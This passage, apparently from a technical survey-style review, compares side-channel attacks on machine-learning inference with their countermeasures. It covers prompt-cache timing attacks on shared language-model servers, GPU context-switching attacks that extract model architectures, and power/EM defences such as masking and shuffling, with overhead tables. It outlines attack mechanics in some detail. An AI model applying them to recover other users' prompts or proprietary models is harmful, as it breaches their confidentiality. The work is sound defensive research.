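If customers share this store, an attacker with only an ordinary account can test guesses about another customer's prompt. The attacker sends a known beginning followed by a guess and measures the delay before the first token. A short delay means someone has recently sent the same words.

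Yan and Zhang (2026), in *Mirage*, compared the defences against three published attacks. (Their system has no connection with the processor cache design of the same name.) EarlyBird guesses one token from 467 candidates, and InputSnatch guesses a name and a medical condition from 500 of each. OptiLeak sends its guesses in batches and looks at the order of the replies, because the server answers the prompts with the longest stored match first. The results below are for a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model:

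| Defence | EarlyBird | InputSnatch | OptiLeak | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4% | 59.4% | 68.8% | – |
| Separate store for each customer | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | First token 44–46% later |
| Random value added to each request's cache key | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | First token 44–46% later |
| SafeKV: separate storage for sensitive prompts only | 0.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | None for public prompts |
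| *Mirage*: delayed replies to suspicious guesses | 0.2% | 0.4% | 0.0% | Under 1.5% for public prompts |

Without a defence, EarlyBird succeeded only 6.2% of the time on a model with 1.8 billion parameters. A small model processes prompts so quickly that reusing earlier results saves little time, so the attacker has only a small timing difference to measure. The server handled one request at a time in these tests, which gives a cleaner signal than a busy service would.

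Keeping a separate store for each customer is the simplest defence, but the server has to process the same text again for every customer. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 16 requests in progress, this limited the server to about 14 requests a second. *Mirage* handled about 1.6 times as many under heavy load because it lets the server reuse stored results. It then delays the reply so that its timing looks like that of a reply to new text.

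It decides when to do so by counting. An ordinary user continues a given beginning in one way, while an attacker has to try many. Yan and Zhang start from a lower limit on the number of guesses, which for an attacker who makes almost no errors is

k ≥ H / C

where H is the information in the secret and C is the most that one reply can reveal, both in bits. One of 467 equally likely tokens holds about 8.9 bits, so at one bit per reply an attacker needs at least nine guesses. Testing candidates one at a time takes 234 on average. *Mirage* answers the first new continuation of a sensitive beginning normally and delays the replies to later ones, so that each reveals almost nothing. If C fell to 0.01 bits, the limit would rise to almost 900 guesses.

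A single legitimate request for a sensitive text still got its first token after 150 milliseconds. During an attack on that text, everyone who used it waited 418 milliseconds for the first token. An attacker could therefore slow down other users on purpose, though only to about the speed they would get without a shared store.

The system works only if it correctly identifies which beginnings are sensitive, because it never delays requests that it treats as public. Its protection also weakens over time. After two quick guesses, a text falls back below the threshold if no new guesses arrive for 138 seconds. An attacker who waited that long between guesses would need about 18 hours to try all 467 candidates. Yan and Zhang reasonably expect a busy server to have discarded the stored text long before then, but a quiet server might keep it.

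### Leaky DNN: taking turns on a GPU

The Leaky DNN attack, published in 2020, uses spy programs that take turns with the victim's program on a shared GPU. According to Mohammadi and colleagues, the attacker first slows the victim down by starting several small spy programs at once. Each one gets turns on the GPU, so each layer of the victim's network runs over more turns and the attacker gets more measurements of it. After every turn, the attacker reads the GPU's performance counters through CUPTI, NVIDIA's interface for profiling programs. The readings depend on what the victim did in between. For example, a layer that uses a lot of memory pushes the spy's data out of the GPU's caches, so the spy has to fetch it again.

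The attacker has already trained recurrent neural networks, which are suited to sequences, on readings from known models. One set of these networks identifies each layer's type, and others estimate its settings, such as the number of neurons and kernel size. The attack then corrects unlikely results using common design habits, such as pooling normally following convolution. It reconstructed the architectures of the image classifiers ZFNet and VGG-16 with high precision.

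### Keeping customers apart

Four defences follow from how this attack works, but none seems to have been tested against Leaky DNN itself. Mohammadi and colleagues list balanced logic and dummy operations as protection against context-switching leaks too, but describe no experiment that supports this.

**Restricting the counters** is the easiest countermeasure. Since 2019, NVIDIA's drivers have by default let only administrators read them. This does not slow inference, though developers lose a useful tool. Cloud customers are often administrators of their own virtual machines, so the restriction works only if the provider enforces it where customers can't change it. A spy program can also time its own work with an ordinary clock, which gives a cruder signal than the counters. It is not yet known how much of the architecture that signal would reveal.

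**Ending time-sharing between customers** stops an attacker from taking turns with the victim on the same GPU, which the attack depends on. The provider gives each customer a whole GPU for as long as they rent it. The network runs at full speed, but the customer pays for idle hardware. Someone who uses the GPU 30% of the time pays for more than three times the capacity they need. There is no extra cost for a large language model that fills several GPUs anyway. A server with several linked GPUs may still leak. Mohammadi and colleagues cite *Spy in the GPU-box*, in which an attacker on one GPU competed for another GPU's cache and inferred information about the model running there.

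**Partitioning** is a compromise between the two. NVIDIA's Multi-Instance GPU feature, available on its data-centre chips since 2020, divides one GPU into as many as seven parts, each with its own processing units and share of cache and memory. Programs in different parts run at the same time instead of taking turns, so the signal that Leaky DNN relies on should disappear between them. It could return if a provider lets two customers take turns within one part. A fixed division also wastes some capacity, because a program cannot use idle units in another part.

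The separation is incomplete, so a provider cannot treat the parts as separate chips. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023) showed that the parts still shared a cache for address translation, which converts the addresses a program uses into physical ones, and used that cache to send messages between two parts. Both programs cooperated in that experiment, which is much easier than spying on a victim who does not, so it does not show that an attacker could recover a network's layers this way.

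**Disguising the architecture** changes the network so that even good measurements point the attacker to a different one. NeurObfuscator, a tool from 2021, widens layers, splits them into branches and inserts extra ones without changing the network's answers. For example, it can add channels that contribute only zeros, or a layer that passes its input on unchanged. It also alters how the compiler merges and schedules operations. The owner sets a limit on how much slower the network may become, and a search program looks for the combination of changes that maximizes the attacker's error within that limit. This error is the number of layers the attacker would have to add, remove or change to turn the extracted sequence of layers into the real one.

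NeurObfuscator's designers tested it against learned models that use a GPU's execution records, such as the duration and memory traffic of each operation. The attack in Leaky DNN also uses learned models in its final stage, but its measurements are less direct, so the disguise might work better against it, or the small changes might be lost in the noise. The closest comparison for slowdown is Hong and colleagues' defence against cache attacks, which also added layers and paths and took 34% more time. NeurObfuscator's budget lets the owner choose a much smaller slowdown, but this weakens the disguise.

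Protection may be weak even when the attacker's estimate of the architecture has a large error. Widening layers and adding new ones leaves a network at least as capable as before, so an attacker who copies the disguised architecture and trains it may get a model that is slower than the original but just as accurate.

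## Which attack classes does each countermeasure cover?

The survey by Mohammadi and colleagues includes a table that maps nine defences to attack classes and marks their overheads with arrows. The table is a useful starting point, but it contains no measurements and doesn't show which secret each defence protects. The version below replaces the arrows with words and adds the research the survey cites for each defence.

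| Defence | Attack classes | Overhead | Research cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | Power, EM | More latency, moderate power | Two masked network accelerators |
| Hiding and balanced logic | Power, EM, timing, context switching | More area and latency | None |
| Shuffling | Timing, cache | More latency and power, lower throughput | One chip with a power defence |
| Noise | Power, EM | More power, perhaps lower efficiency | AIAShield |
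| Shielding and filtering | Power, EM | More area and expense, little latency | None |
| Cache partitioning | Cache | More memory, slower shared systems | One study of GPU caches |
| Cache randomization | Cache | More latency, moderate slowdown | The same study |
| Dummy operations | Cache, timing, context switching | Longer running time, much extra computation | One study of cache attacks |
| Runtime detection | Cache | Moderate latency, depending on how closely it monitors | Work mostly on ciphers |

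The masking row is accurate for power attacks, but its overheads are misleading. BoMaNet's masked circuit took only 3.5% longer than the unmasked one but was 5.9 times as large, and the row lists latency but not area. On the MIT chip, masking raised energy use 5.5 times, which is too much to call moderate.

The shuffling row contradicts the survey's text. The table lists timing and cache attacks for shuffling and omits power and EM. In the text, Mohammadi and colleagues discuss shuffling among the countermeasures for power and EM leakage, and explain that a random order makes the power trace unpredictable. The one chip they cite for it, by Fang and colleagues, has a defence against power attacks. The table entry may be an editing mistake, because shuffling does little against timing or cache attacks. A shuffled layer performs the same operations and takes about as long, and an attacker who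 counts calls to a library function gets the same count in any order.

The survey lists two countermeasures as protecting against context-switching attacks but cites no experiment for either. The claim for balanced logic is hard to believe, because a circuit that always switches the same number of bits still takes longer for a large layer than for a small one and still moves more data through the GPU's caches. A spy program measures those differences.

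The survey's only source for dummy operations is Hong and colleagues, who tested decoys against a cache attack. The wider claim is at least plausible here, since extra work changes how long the victim runs and how much memory it uses. *InferNet* (2023), which describes an attack that infers a network's architecture from GPU profiling data, recommends dummy computations for this reason but does not test them. The computations should vary between runs, or the attacker could filter them out.

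The noise row is based on AIAShield, which hid only the architecture, and only from a voltage sensor on the same chip, so AIAShield doesn't support the EM entry. Flush+Reload still works against cache randomization whenever the attacker shares memory with the victim, although Mohammadi and colleagues write that randomization neutralizes it.

The table's nine rows also omit memory traffic, which the survey treats as a separate source of leakage. The survey describes an attack that used memory traffic to narrow the possible architectures of AlexNet, an early image classifier, down to 24.

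### A table based on evidence

The next table shows the evidence for the main countermeasures against each attack class. "Tested" means researchers tried the defence against that class on a neural network, though not necessarily against the best available attack. "Elsewhere" means they tested it only on other programs, usually ciphers. "Argued" means the claim rests on reasoning alone. "Broken" means an attack defeated it, and a dash means the defence does not cover the class. The timing column includes attacks that use packet sizes.

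| Countermeasure | Power | EM | Cache | Timing | Context switching | Secret protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking on an FPGA | Tested | – | – | – | – | Weights |
| Software shuffling, ordinary Fisher-Yates | Broken | Argued | – | – | – | Weights |
| Software shuffling, repaired | Tested | Argued | – | – | – | Weights |
| BlackJack | Tested | Argued | – | Argued | – | Weights |
| MACPruning | Broken | Tested | – | – | – | First-layer weights |
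| Random delays | – | – | – | Tested | – | Activation function |
| Noise from AIAShield | Tested | Argued | – | – | – | Architecture |
| Balanced logic | Tested | Broken | – | Argued | Argued | Values inside the balanced circuit |
| Shields and filters | Elsewhere | Argued | – | – | – | Not established for networks |
| Alternating weights | Argued | Tested | – | – | – | Weights |
| Cache partitioning | – | – | Elsewhere | – | – | Architecture, user's text |
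| Cache randomization | – | – | Elsewhere | – | – | Architecture, user's text |
| Oblivious memory | – | – | Tested | – | – | Architecture |
| Runtime detection | – | – | Elsewhere | – | – | Architecture, user's text |
| Decoy networks | – | – | Tested | Argued | Argued | Architecture |
| NeurObfuscator | – | Argued | Argued | Tested | Argued | Architecture |
| Constant-time code | – | – | Argued | Tested | – | Inputs |
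| Randomized GPU memory requests | – | – | – | Elsewhere | – | Cipher keys |
| Padded network traffic | – | – | – | Tested | – | User's text |
| Separate prompt stores | – | – | – | Tested | – | User's text |
| Whole or partitioned GPU per customer | – | – | Argued | – | Argued | Architecture |

The table shows no countermeasure tested against more than one attack class, and none tested against context-switching attacks. Other designs in the same family can have a wider scope. For example, the MIT team built its masked chip to protect both inputs and weights against power and EM attacks.

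Dubey and colleagues describe their masked FPGA design as resistant to timing and memory attacks. That resistance comes from hardware that runs in constant time and keeps the whole network on the chip, so the unmasked version has it too. They address power leakage but not EM leakage. For balanced logic, they cite earlier work in which a localized EM attack succeeded against a well-balanced dual-rail circuit.

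MACPruning is still marked "Tested" under EM because its designers measured EM signals, while *Double Strike* broke it using power measurements. The patterns that revealed the skipped operations come from the program's execution path, so they probably appear in EM traces too.

The EM entries for shuffling are recommendations. *CSI Neural Network* (2018), which described an early EM attack that recovered the architecture and weights, proposed shuffling and masking as countermeasures but warned that both need a true random number generator, which typically adds large area and performance overheads.

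*NeurObfuscator* (Li, He and colleagues, 2021) claims the widest coverage, with three attackers considered. The weakest sees only how long each GPU operation takes, the next also sees memory traffic, and the strongest also sees cache counters, which the paper associates with context switching. With 2% more running time, the tool made the extracted layer sequence of ResNet-18 differ from the real one by 44 changes. In another example, a convolution with 64 input and 128 output channels looked like one with 207 and 93. The tests did not use a spy program's measurements, so the context-switching entry remains "Argued".

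*Hardware/Software Obfuscation against Timing Side-channel Attack on a GPU* (2020) illustrates why "Elsewhere" should not count as coverage. When many GPU threads read memory at once, the GPU merges requests for neighbouring addresses. In AES, the addresses of the table look-ups depend on the key, so the number of merged requests and the running time also depend on it. The paper's defence rotates the look-up table and varies how the GPU merges requests. A convolution reads the same addresses whatever its weights are, so it hardly has this leak, and the defence could work perfectly for AES without protecting anything a network's owner cares about.

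### What stays exposed

Every defence in the table that protects the weights leaves the architecture at least partly visible. On a microcontroller, an attacker can count a layer's neurons from a single trace because each neuron's multiplications end with an activation function. Neither masking nor shuffling changes that. This matters little if the owner uses a published architecture, but an owner who needs to keep the architecture secret needs a second defence.

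Disguising a model's architecture does not protect its weights. An attacker who recovers the disguised layers and their weights still has a working copy of the model.

Inputs are the most neglected secret. Kurian and colleagues state that their alternating weights do not protect inputs, and Dubey and colleagues exclude them from the start. Defences against cache attacks may also fail to protect them. *Stealthy Inference Attack on DNN via Cache-based Side-Channel Attacks* used Flush+Reload to work out the label of a user's input by comparing the victim's activity with a database of earlier runs. Hong and colleagues tested their decoys only against an attacker who counts layers. An attacker who looks for small differences between inputs might still find those differences, especially if the decoy behaves the same way for every input.

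### Combining defences

Since each defence has gaps, designers can combine several. Masking and shuffling complement each other because masking stops first-order attacks and shuffling makes the remaining second-order attacks harder. Dubey and colleagues added shuffling to their masked design for this purpose.

The second-order attack on MaskedNet took 3,700 traces. If the chip also shuffled the 1,024 neurons of a layer, then by a rough calculation an attacker who looked at one position would need about 3.9 billion traces under the n² rule, and one who combined all the positions would need about 3.8 million. If the starting point were visible in the trace, the attacker could realign the traces and would again need 3,700.

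The published tests don't show which of these figures is most accurate. In their introduction, Dubey and colleagues claim that shuffling raises second-order security to at least 3 million traces, but they describe only first-order tests of the shuffled design. The masked design's hidden layers had already passed first-order tests without shuffling. The benefit of combining masking with shuffling is therefore plausible but poorly documented.

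Shuffling can also damage masking if it changes the order of the shares. A processor can leak one value while it handles the next, as in *Double Strike*, so programmers should keep the two shares of a secret apart. Suppose the shares of the number 6 (0110 in binary) are 1001 and 1111, and a random order sometimes puts them next to each other. If the second share overwrites the first in a register, two bits change, which is also the number of ones in 6. The average signal then depends on the secret, and a first-order attack becomes possible again. Dubey and colleagues avoid this problem by changing only the starting neuron and keeping the order within each neuron.

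### BlackJack against timing and fault attacks

A single defence may also cover several kinds of attack. Ganesan and colleagues argue that BlackJack, their shuffling circuit, stops timing and fault attacks too, but they tested neither claim.

The timing attack uses very small floating-point numbers. The smallest positive number in the normal 32-bit format is 2⁻¹²⁶, and processors handle smaller results by a slower method. On one x86 processor, a multiplication took 124 clock cycles when the result was below this threshold and 10 otherwise. The attacker lowers an input until multiplying it by the weight becomes slower. If this happens just below an input of 2⁻¹²⁴, the weight's absolute value is 2⁻¹²⁶ / 2⁻¹²⁴, or 0.25.

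Shuffling seems to hide only part of the information about the weights. According to Ganesan and colleagues, it prevents this search because the attacker no longer knows which multiplication was slow. But a slow multiplication lengthens the whole run by the same amount wherever it occurs. An attacker could set all the other inputs to zero, so that only multiplications with the chosen input can be slow. The total time would then reveal the sizes of that input's weights, although not which neuron each belongs to. The networks in their experiments used fixed-point numbers, which do not have this leak.

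The argument that random ordering protects against fault attacks is stronger. A fault attack disturbs the chip, for example with a laser, to make the network give a wrong answer. Ganesan and colleagues cite an attack that needed only four precisely placed faults. If a layer computes its 128 neurons in a fully random order, faults at four fixed moments would hit four particular neurons in only about one run in 10.7 million. Random ordering doesn't help if the attacker changes a weight in memory before the network runs.

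### When one defence undermines another

Adding a randomized countermeasure to a constant-time program can make its running time vary again. For example, MACPruning skips some pixels at random. If it is added to a network's first layer that was written to take the same number of clock cycles on every run, runs that skip more pixels will finish sooner. An attacker can use the spread of many run times to estimate how many pixels the device sometimes skips and how many it always processes. With a power trace, the attacker can also see which pixels are in each group.

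Removing the branches does not solve this. *Double Strike* describes a version that replaces the if/else instruction with an unconditional jump to a calculated address, which is that of either a "multiply" or a "skip" function. The two functions still do different work, so their signals differ.

Noise generation may also conflict with masking because of heat. More noise should normally strengthen masking, but a large noise generator heats the chip, and Puškáč and colleagues cite research by Mehta and colleagues (2024) on heat-induced power leakage from masked neural networks. A designer who combines the two countermeasures should repeat the leakage test with the chip at its operating temperature.

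### Why the overheads do not simply combine

Two defences together can have a lower or higher overhead than the sum of their separate overheads. Shuffling added only 16 look-up tables to Dubey and colleagues' masked design, probably in part because the design already had random number generators for the masks. An unmasked chip would need to add a generator for shuffling.

The opposite can happen when two defences compete for the same resource. For example, a program might have 0.8 megabytes of weights and a 2-megabyte cache. Masking the weights doubles them to 1.6 megabytes, which still fits. Partitioning the cache leaves the program 1 megabyte, which is enough for the original weights. With both defences, the 1.6 megabytes of weights no longer fit in the 1 megabyte of cache, so the program has to keep fetching weights from slower memory. Adding or multiplying the two separate slowdowns would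 not predict the combined slowdown, so designers have to measure the combination they intend to use.

### A camera in an attacker's hands

Someone who buys or steals a camera can attach probes, choose the inputs and record as many runs as they like. They can also practise on a second camera of the same model. The weights are the main secret, and power and EM attacks are the main threats. A shield adds little protection against this attacker.

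For a new product, the best-supported choice is a chip with masking, ideally with shuffling as well. The designer should ask for second-order tests and for evidence on EM attacks. If the network does not fit on the chip, the connection to external memory also needs protection, which Dubey and colleagues leave out of scope. They also leave out fault attacks, although someone who holds the camera could well attempt them.

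Cameras already on the market have fewer options. If the camera uses a microcontroller, an update could add software masking or repaired software shuffling. If it uses an Edge TPU, the only defence in the table designed for the unmodified chip is alternating weights, which slows attacks without making them impractical.

If someone secretly attaches a probe to a camera that is still in use, the secret to protect becomes the image of a passer-by. Most of these defences do not cover it, but the MIT chip does.

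### A model on a rented, shared GPU

On a shared machine, the attacker is another customer who can run programs but has no physical access. Masking would slow the network down and protect against a physical probe, which this attacker doesn't have. The network's architecture is the secret most at risk, and it can leak through context switching and shared caches.

Renting the whole GPU is the simplest defence. A customer who can't afford that should look for a provider that partitions the GPU and blocks access to the performance counters. The provider also has to control the driver, because Li and colleagues assume that an attacker with an ordinary account can install an older driver to get the counters back. *InferNet* suggests making the profiling data less precise as well, which would let developers keep some use of the profiler.

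Partitioning still leaves the address-translation cache shared. *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024) describes a channel through such a cache that carried 81 kilobits per second between two cooperating programs on one GPU. A victim program that does not cooperate would probably leak far less.

The owner could add NeurObfuscator, since its protection is uncertain but it increases running time by only 2%. The owner should also consider the main processor, because Hong and colleagues' cache attack is still possible when a private GPU is on a server with a shared processor.

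### A language-model service reached over the network

Users of a language-model service mostly need protection for their text. Two kinds of outside attacker can threaten it, and each requires a different defence. The provider can pad every message to a fixed size to protect against an eavesdropper on the network, as long as the padding reaches the user's device. It can also keep each customer's prompt store separate to protect against another customer who tests guesses about someone's prompt.

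Neither defence can replace the other, because padding does not change how soon the first token arrives and separate stores do not change packet sizes. If a provider has to choose one, the choice should depend on its users. Padding matters most for people whose internet connection may be under surveillance, and separate stores matter most for companies that put confidential text into their prompts.

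The survey's table includes neither of these defences, and most of the nine defences it does list would not help against these two attackers. Those defences become relevant again if the provider runs its models on rented machines, where other customers may share the processor's cache. The provider then also needs the protections from the shared-GPU case, and should either look up tokens on the GPU or keep other customers off the processor.

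## Can the overheads of hardware and software defences be compared?

The survey by Mohammadi and colleagues marks the extra latency of masking with a single upward arrow. For the two masked FPGA designs from Dubey and colleagues, that arrow represents 127% more time in MaskedNet and about 3% more in BoMaNet. The percentages can also mislead, because BoMaNet's unprotected version was already so slow that its smaller percentage increase adds more than 20 times as many milliseconds to each inference as MaskedNet's does.

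### One circuit, several area figures

In their 2021 article, Dubey and colleagues list the components of BoMaNet's circuit with and without masking:

| Component | Unmasked | Masked | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-up tables (LUTs) | 1,833 | 9,818 | 5.4 |
| Flip-flops | 1,125 | 7,709 | 6.9 (printed as 6.8) |
| LUTs and flip-flops together | 2,958 | 17,527 | 5.9 |
| Memory blocks | 163 | 163 | 1.0 |

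All of these are correct measures of area. The abstract of the 2021 article uses 5.4, while the original BoMaNet paper gave 5.9 for practically the same circuit, so someone who read only the two abstracts might think the design had shrunk by almost a tenth.

The researchers prefer to count LUTs, which usually run out before flip-flops do, but here memory runs out first. The unmasked network uses 95% of the 172 memory blocks on their Spartan-6 chip but only 4% of its 46,648 LUTs. Masking raises LUT use to 21%. The masked network still fits on the same chip, so a manufacturer who had already chosen that chip would pay nothing extra for parts.

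On a dedicated chip, logic gates and memory both take up silicon, but masking added only gates here and left the memory unchanged. If memory took up 80% of an unmasked chip, making the remaining 20% 5.9 times as large would roughly double the total area. This is probably one reason why the MIT team's masked chip, whose area figure includes memory, grew by only 64%.

### The same ratio on different baselines

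MaskedNet and BoMaNet classify the same handwritten digits with networks of almost the same size. MaskedNet adds up to 1,024 numbers at once, while BoMaNet has a single adder. Both ran at 24 MHz in the tests:

| Design | LUTs and flip-flops | Clock cycles | Time per inference | Area × cycles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaskedNet, unmasked | 39,029 | 3,192 | 0.13 ms | 0.12 billion |
| MaskedNet, masked | 88,798 | 7,248 | 0.30 ms | 0.64 billion |
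| BoMaNet, unmasked | 2,958 | 2.85 million | 119 ms | 8.4 billion |
| BoMaNet, masked | 17,457 | 2.94 million | 123 ms | 51 billion |

Masking multiplies the area-delay product by 5.2 in MaskedNet and by 6.1 in BoMaNet, each relative to its own unprotected baseline. Despite these similar ratios, BoMaNet's masked design has 80 times the area-delay product of MaskedNet's. The unprotected designs already differed by a factor of 68.

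The ratios also rank the designs in the wrong order for anyone with a fixed limit on area or time. BoMaNet has the higher area ratio (5.9 against 2.3) but adds only 14,499 components, while MaskedNet adds 49,769. BoMaNet's time ratio is lower, but it adds about 4 milliseconds, while MaskedNet adds 0.17 milliseconds.

Dubey and colleagues warn that comparing the two designs directly is unfair, and they divide 80 by 68 to get 1.18, which removes most of the effect of parallelism. This ratio suggests that Boolean masking throughout takes about 18% more area-delay than MaskedNet's mixture of masking and hiding, a modest increase for closing the sign-bit leak. Dubey and colleagues attribute the factor of 80 to their improved design, but the component counts show that it belongs to the original, and that the improved design gives about 74.

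Software overheads depend on the baseline just as much. Puškáč and colleagues report that, for 1,000 inputs, their repaired shuffling algorithm takes 3.38 times as long as the ordinary one, but that its overhead for a whole layer of that size is only 0.49%. The second figure is small because shuffling the list takes up very little of the layer's running time.

MACPruning, the defence that skips input pixels at random, looks inexpensive for a similar reason. Ding and colleagues give a formula for the clock cycles that their version with a map of important pixels needs in the first layer:

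cycles = ((8 + D) × p + 13 − 8q) × M

Here M is the number of multiplications in the layer, p is the share of pixels the device keeps, q is the share it never skips, and D is the delay when the program jumps to another instruction. With their values (D = 3, p = 0.7 and q = 0.4), the first layer takes 17.5 cycles per multiplication, 2.9 times the 6 cycles it takes in the unprotected network. MobileNetV2's total running time rises by only 0.61% because the first layer accounts for a tiny part of it.

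Ding and colleagues compare MACPruning's 0.61% overhead with the 127% that masking added to all of MaskedNet. A fairer comparison would mask only the first layer of MobileNetV2, on the same kind of processor. That layer takes between 0.3% and 0.6% of the running time, based on the cycle formulas and measured totals. If masking in software made it 5.6 times as slow, as Athanasiou and colleagues found for a fully connected network on a Cortex-M4, the whole network would take roughly 1.5% to 3% longer. Masking would still add more time than MACPruning, but only a few times as much rather than about 200 times.

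### Errors in copied figures

Published figures for the same measurements sometimes differ. Dubey and colleagues state in MaskedNet's abstract that masking multiplies latency by 2.8 and area by 2.3, but the cycle counts in their results table give a latency ratio of 2.27. They may have swapped the two factors, since the number of LUTs grew 2.7 times. However, 2.3 is also the correct area ratio if area means LUTs and flip-flops together, so only the latency figure of 2.8 is certainly wrong.

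Later papers cite different figures for MaskedNet's slowdown. Ding and colleagues cite a 127% increase in cycles, which agrees with the table in the MaskedNet paper. Puškáč and colleagues write that MaskedNet takes twice as long, following the rounded figure in the paper's text. Ganesan and colleagues repeat the figure of 2.8 from its abstract.

An error in BoMaNet's reported latency matters more. Dubey and colleagues reported a 3.5% increase, and the rounded cycle counts in their table give 3.2%, but Puškáč and colleagues cite a "3.5× latency overhead". With that overhead, an inference would take about 416 milliseconds instead of 123. A designer who relied on this citation would reject BoMaNet as too slow, although its main overhead is area.

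Citing the worst figures from several designs together can also mislead. Ganesan and colleagues write that masked accelerators add up to 2.8 times the latency and up to 5.9 times the area. The first figure comes from MaskedNet and the second from BoMaNet, and neither design has both. BoMaNet's designers accepted the extra area to avoid a delay.

The results for BlackJack, the hardware shuffling circuit, contain a smaller error. Ganesan and colleagues report an average increase in running time of 0.56% over seven networks, but the seven values in their table average 0.65%. Their average for software shuffling, 101%, is correct. The error in the hardware figure is too small to affect any decision, but it is a reason to recalculate averages before copying them.

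### Overhead per unit of protection

Dividing overhead by protection seems a natural way to compare defences of different strengths. The next table divides each defence's added running time by its protection, which is the factor by which the defence raises the number of traces an attacker needs.

| Defence and attack | Added time | Protection factor | Added time per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| MACPruning, as its designers calculated | 0.61% | about 1 million | 0.0000006% |
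| MACPruning, after *Double Strike* | 0.61% | about 1 | 0.61% |
| MaskedNet, first-order attack | 127% | at least 500 | at most 0.25% |
| MaskedNet, second-order attack | 127% | about 19 | 6.9% |

The first row uses the tenth weight in a sequence of unimportant pixels, each of which the device skips half the time. By this measure, MACPruning's figure looked more than 400,000 times better than the most favourable one for MaskedNet. *Double Strike* then recovered nearly all the important weights it targeted, about as well as an ordinary attack on the unprotected network. Almost all the apparent advantage came from a theoretical calculation that assumed the attacker could not see which operations the device skipped.

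The measure is also flawed. MACPruning has been broken and no longer protects the weights that matter, yet it still scores better than MaskedNet under a second-order attack (0.61% against 6.9%). A defence that did nothing and took no time would get a perfect score of zero. A designer should first decide how much protection a product needs, then compare overheads only among the defences that provide it.

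The protection factor is relative to the number of traces needed to break the unprotected network, which differs between studies. It was 100 in Ganesan and colleagues' experiments and 200 in the attack on MaskedNet with its masks switched off. Ding and colleagues start from 1,000 and regard a factor of 1,000 as a successful defence, because the attacker then needs a million traces. The same factor would raise the number to only 100,000 for the network that Ganesan and colleagues attacked.

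MaskedNet's first-order factor depends on which unmasked operation is the baseline. The researchers stopped the attack on the masked design at 100,000 traces, which is 500 times the 200 traces above but only about twice the 45,000 they needed to attack weights in the unmasked adder tree.

Absolute numbers of traces avoid this problem, but they still measure different things. BoMaNet's 2 million traces come from a leakage test, while MaskedNet's 100,000 come from an attempt to recover secrets. Detecting a leak is easier than exploiting it, so the leakage test is usually harder to pass.

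### Shuffling in hardware and in software

Shuffling offers the closest comparison between hardware and software. Ganesan and colleagues simulated both on the same processor, with the same seven programs:

| Program | Added time, software | Added time, BlackJack |
|---|---|---|
| Digit classifier, fully connected | 76% | 1.15% |
| Digit classifier, convolutional | 40% | 0.19% |
| Spoken keyword detector | 59% | 1.12% |
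| Activity classifier | 271% | 0.21% |
| Gesture classifier | 100% | 0.14% |
| Heartbeat anomaly detector | 75% | 1.17% |
| Seizure detector | 87% | 0.58% |

The extra running time also uses energy. If the processor draws the same power throughout, software shuffling roughly doubles the energy per inference. BlackJack raises power by 3.28% and running time by about 0.65%, so energy rises by about 4%. If a battery used only for inference lasted 12 months without either defence, it would last about 6 months with software shuffling and about 11.5 months with BlackJack.

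The gap would be smaller with software that shuffled less often. Ganesan and colleagues' program draws a new order for every neuron, while Puškáč and colleagues' draws one order for a whole layer. However, the percentages Puškáč and colleagues give for their repair are relative to an already shuffled layer, and BlackJack's are relative to an unshuffled network, so the two can't be compared directly.

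The table gives a nearly like-for-like comparison of hardware and software overheads, but the two versions don't protect equally well. The ordinary Fisher-Yates algorithm leaks the order it produces, so the 101% overhead gave no lasting protection on this processor.

The two approaches also add overhead at different times. Every chip with BlackJack contains the extra circuit, including chips that never run a secret network. Software shuffling uses resources only when it runs, and a developer can leave it out for a public model. If inference accounts for 2% of a device's energy, doubling the energy per inference adds 2% to the total. A shuffling circuit left on between inferences could use more than that.

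BlackJack's area overhead of 2.46% also needs careful reading, because it is measured against a complete microcontroller chip. BlackJack's circuit has four banks, each with two sets of 16 ten-bit registers, or 1,280 bits of storage. BoMaNet's whole unmasked circuit has 1,125 flip-flops, so adding BlackJack's registers would more than double that number. The same defence could therefore have a much larger percentage overhead on a smaller circuit.

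A hardware defence can still require work from programmers. BlackJack adds two instructions to the processor, one to load the registers and one to fetch the next position. Programmers have to insert calls to them in the loops of each network, although a library makes this easier.

No hardware and software measurements of masking are directly comparable. The software from Athanasiou and colleagues uses 32-bit numbers, while MaskedNet and BoMaNet use single-bit weights, so any difference in overhead reflects the networks as well as the platforms. Ganesan and colleagues cite two processors with built-in masking. One doubles the time for neural network inference, and the other, which masks the processor's operations in general, takes 141 times as long. Even among hardware designs, masking's time overhead ranges from about 3% to more than a hundredfold.

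Devices already sold can usually receive only software defences, and only if they have enough spare memory and processing time. An FPGA can also receive hardware defences, because an update can change its circuits. A product running the unmasked BoMaNet on the researchers' Spartan-6 could be updated to the masked version, which would leave four fifths of the chip's LUTs free. The chip has too few LUTs for MaskedNet's masked design, which needs 55,508.

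### From small networks to large models

The masked and shuffled networks in these comparisons have fewer than 3 million weights, many of them single-bit. Large language models have billions of weights of 4 to 16 bits each. Whether a percentage overhead measured on the smaller networks would also apply to these models depends on what causes it, and in several cases the published details are enough to identify the cause.

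BoMaNet's extra time comes almost entirely from its last layer. The chip hides the masked adder's delay by working on 101 neurons at once. The last layer has only 10, so the adder is idle for most of each 101-cycle round. With 1,010 inputs, that layer takes 1,010 × 101 = 102,010 cycles instead of 10,100. The difference is about 92,000 cycles, or 3.2% of the whole inference, which matches the measured increase.

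Layer width therefore matters more than network size. A larger network with wide layers could have an overhead well below 3%, while a network made entirely of ten-neuron layers would run about ten times slower with masking.

The same calculation shows another problem with the baseline in the 2021 article. The improved adder needs only 32 cycles per round, so the last layer should waste much less time, yet Dubey and colleagues report the same 2.94 million cycles as before. This is probably because the improved version has 1,023 neurons in each hidden layer instead of 1,010. It should take only about 1% longer than an unmasked network of the same size.

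MACPruning changes only the first layer, so its overhead shrinks as the rest of the network grows, but is high when the first layer makes up most of the network. By Ding and colleagues' formula, it would nearly triple the running time of the fully connected digit classifier that Ganesan and colleagues tested, in which the first layer holds almost 99% of the weights. The method also does not transfer directly to language models, which begin by looking up a row of numbers for each token. They have no unimportant pixels to skip, and dropping words at random could change what the user asked.

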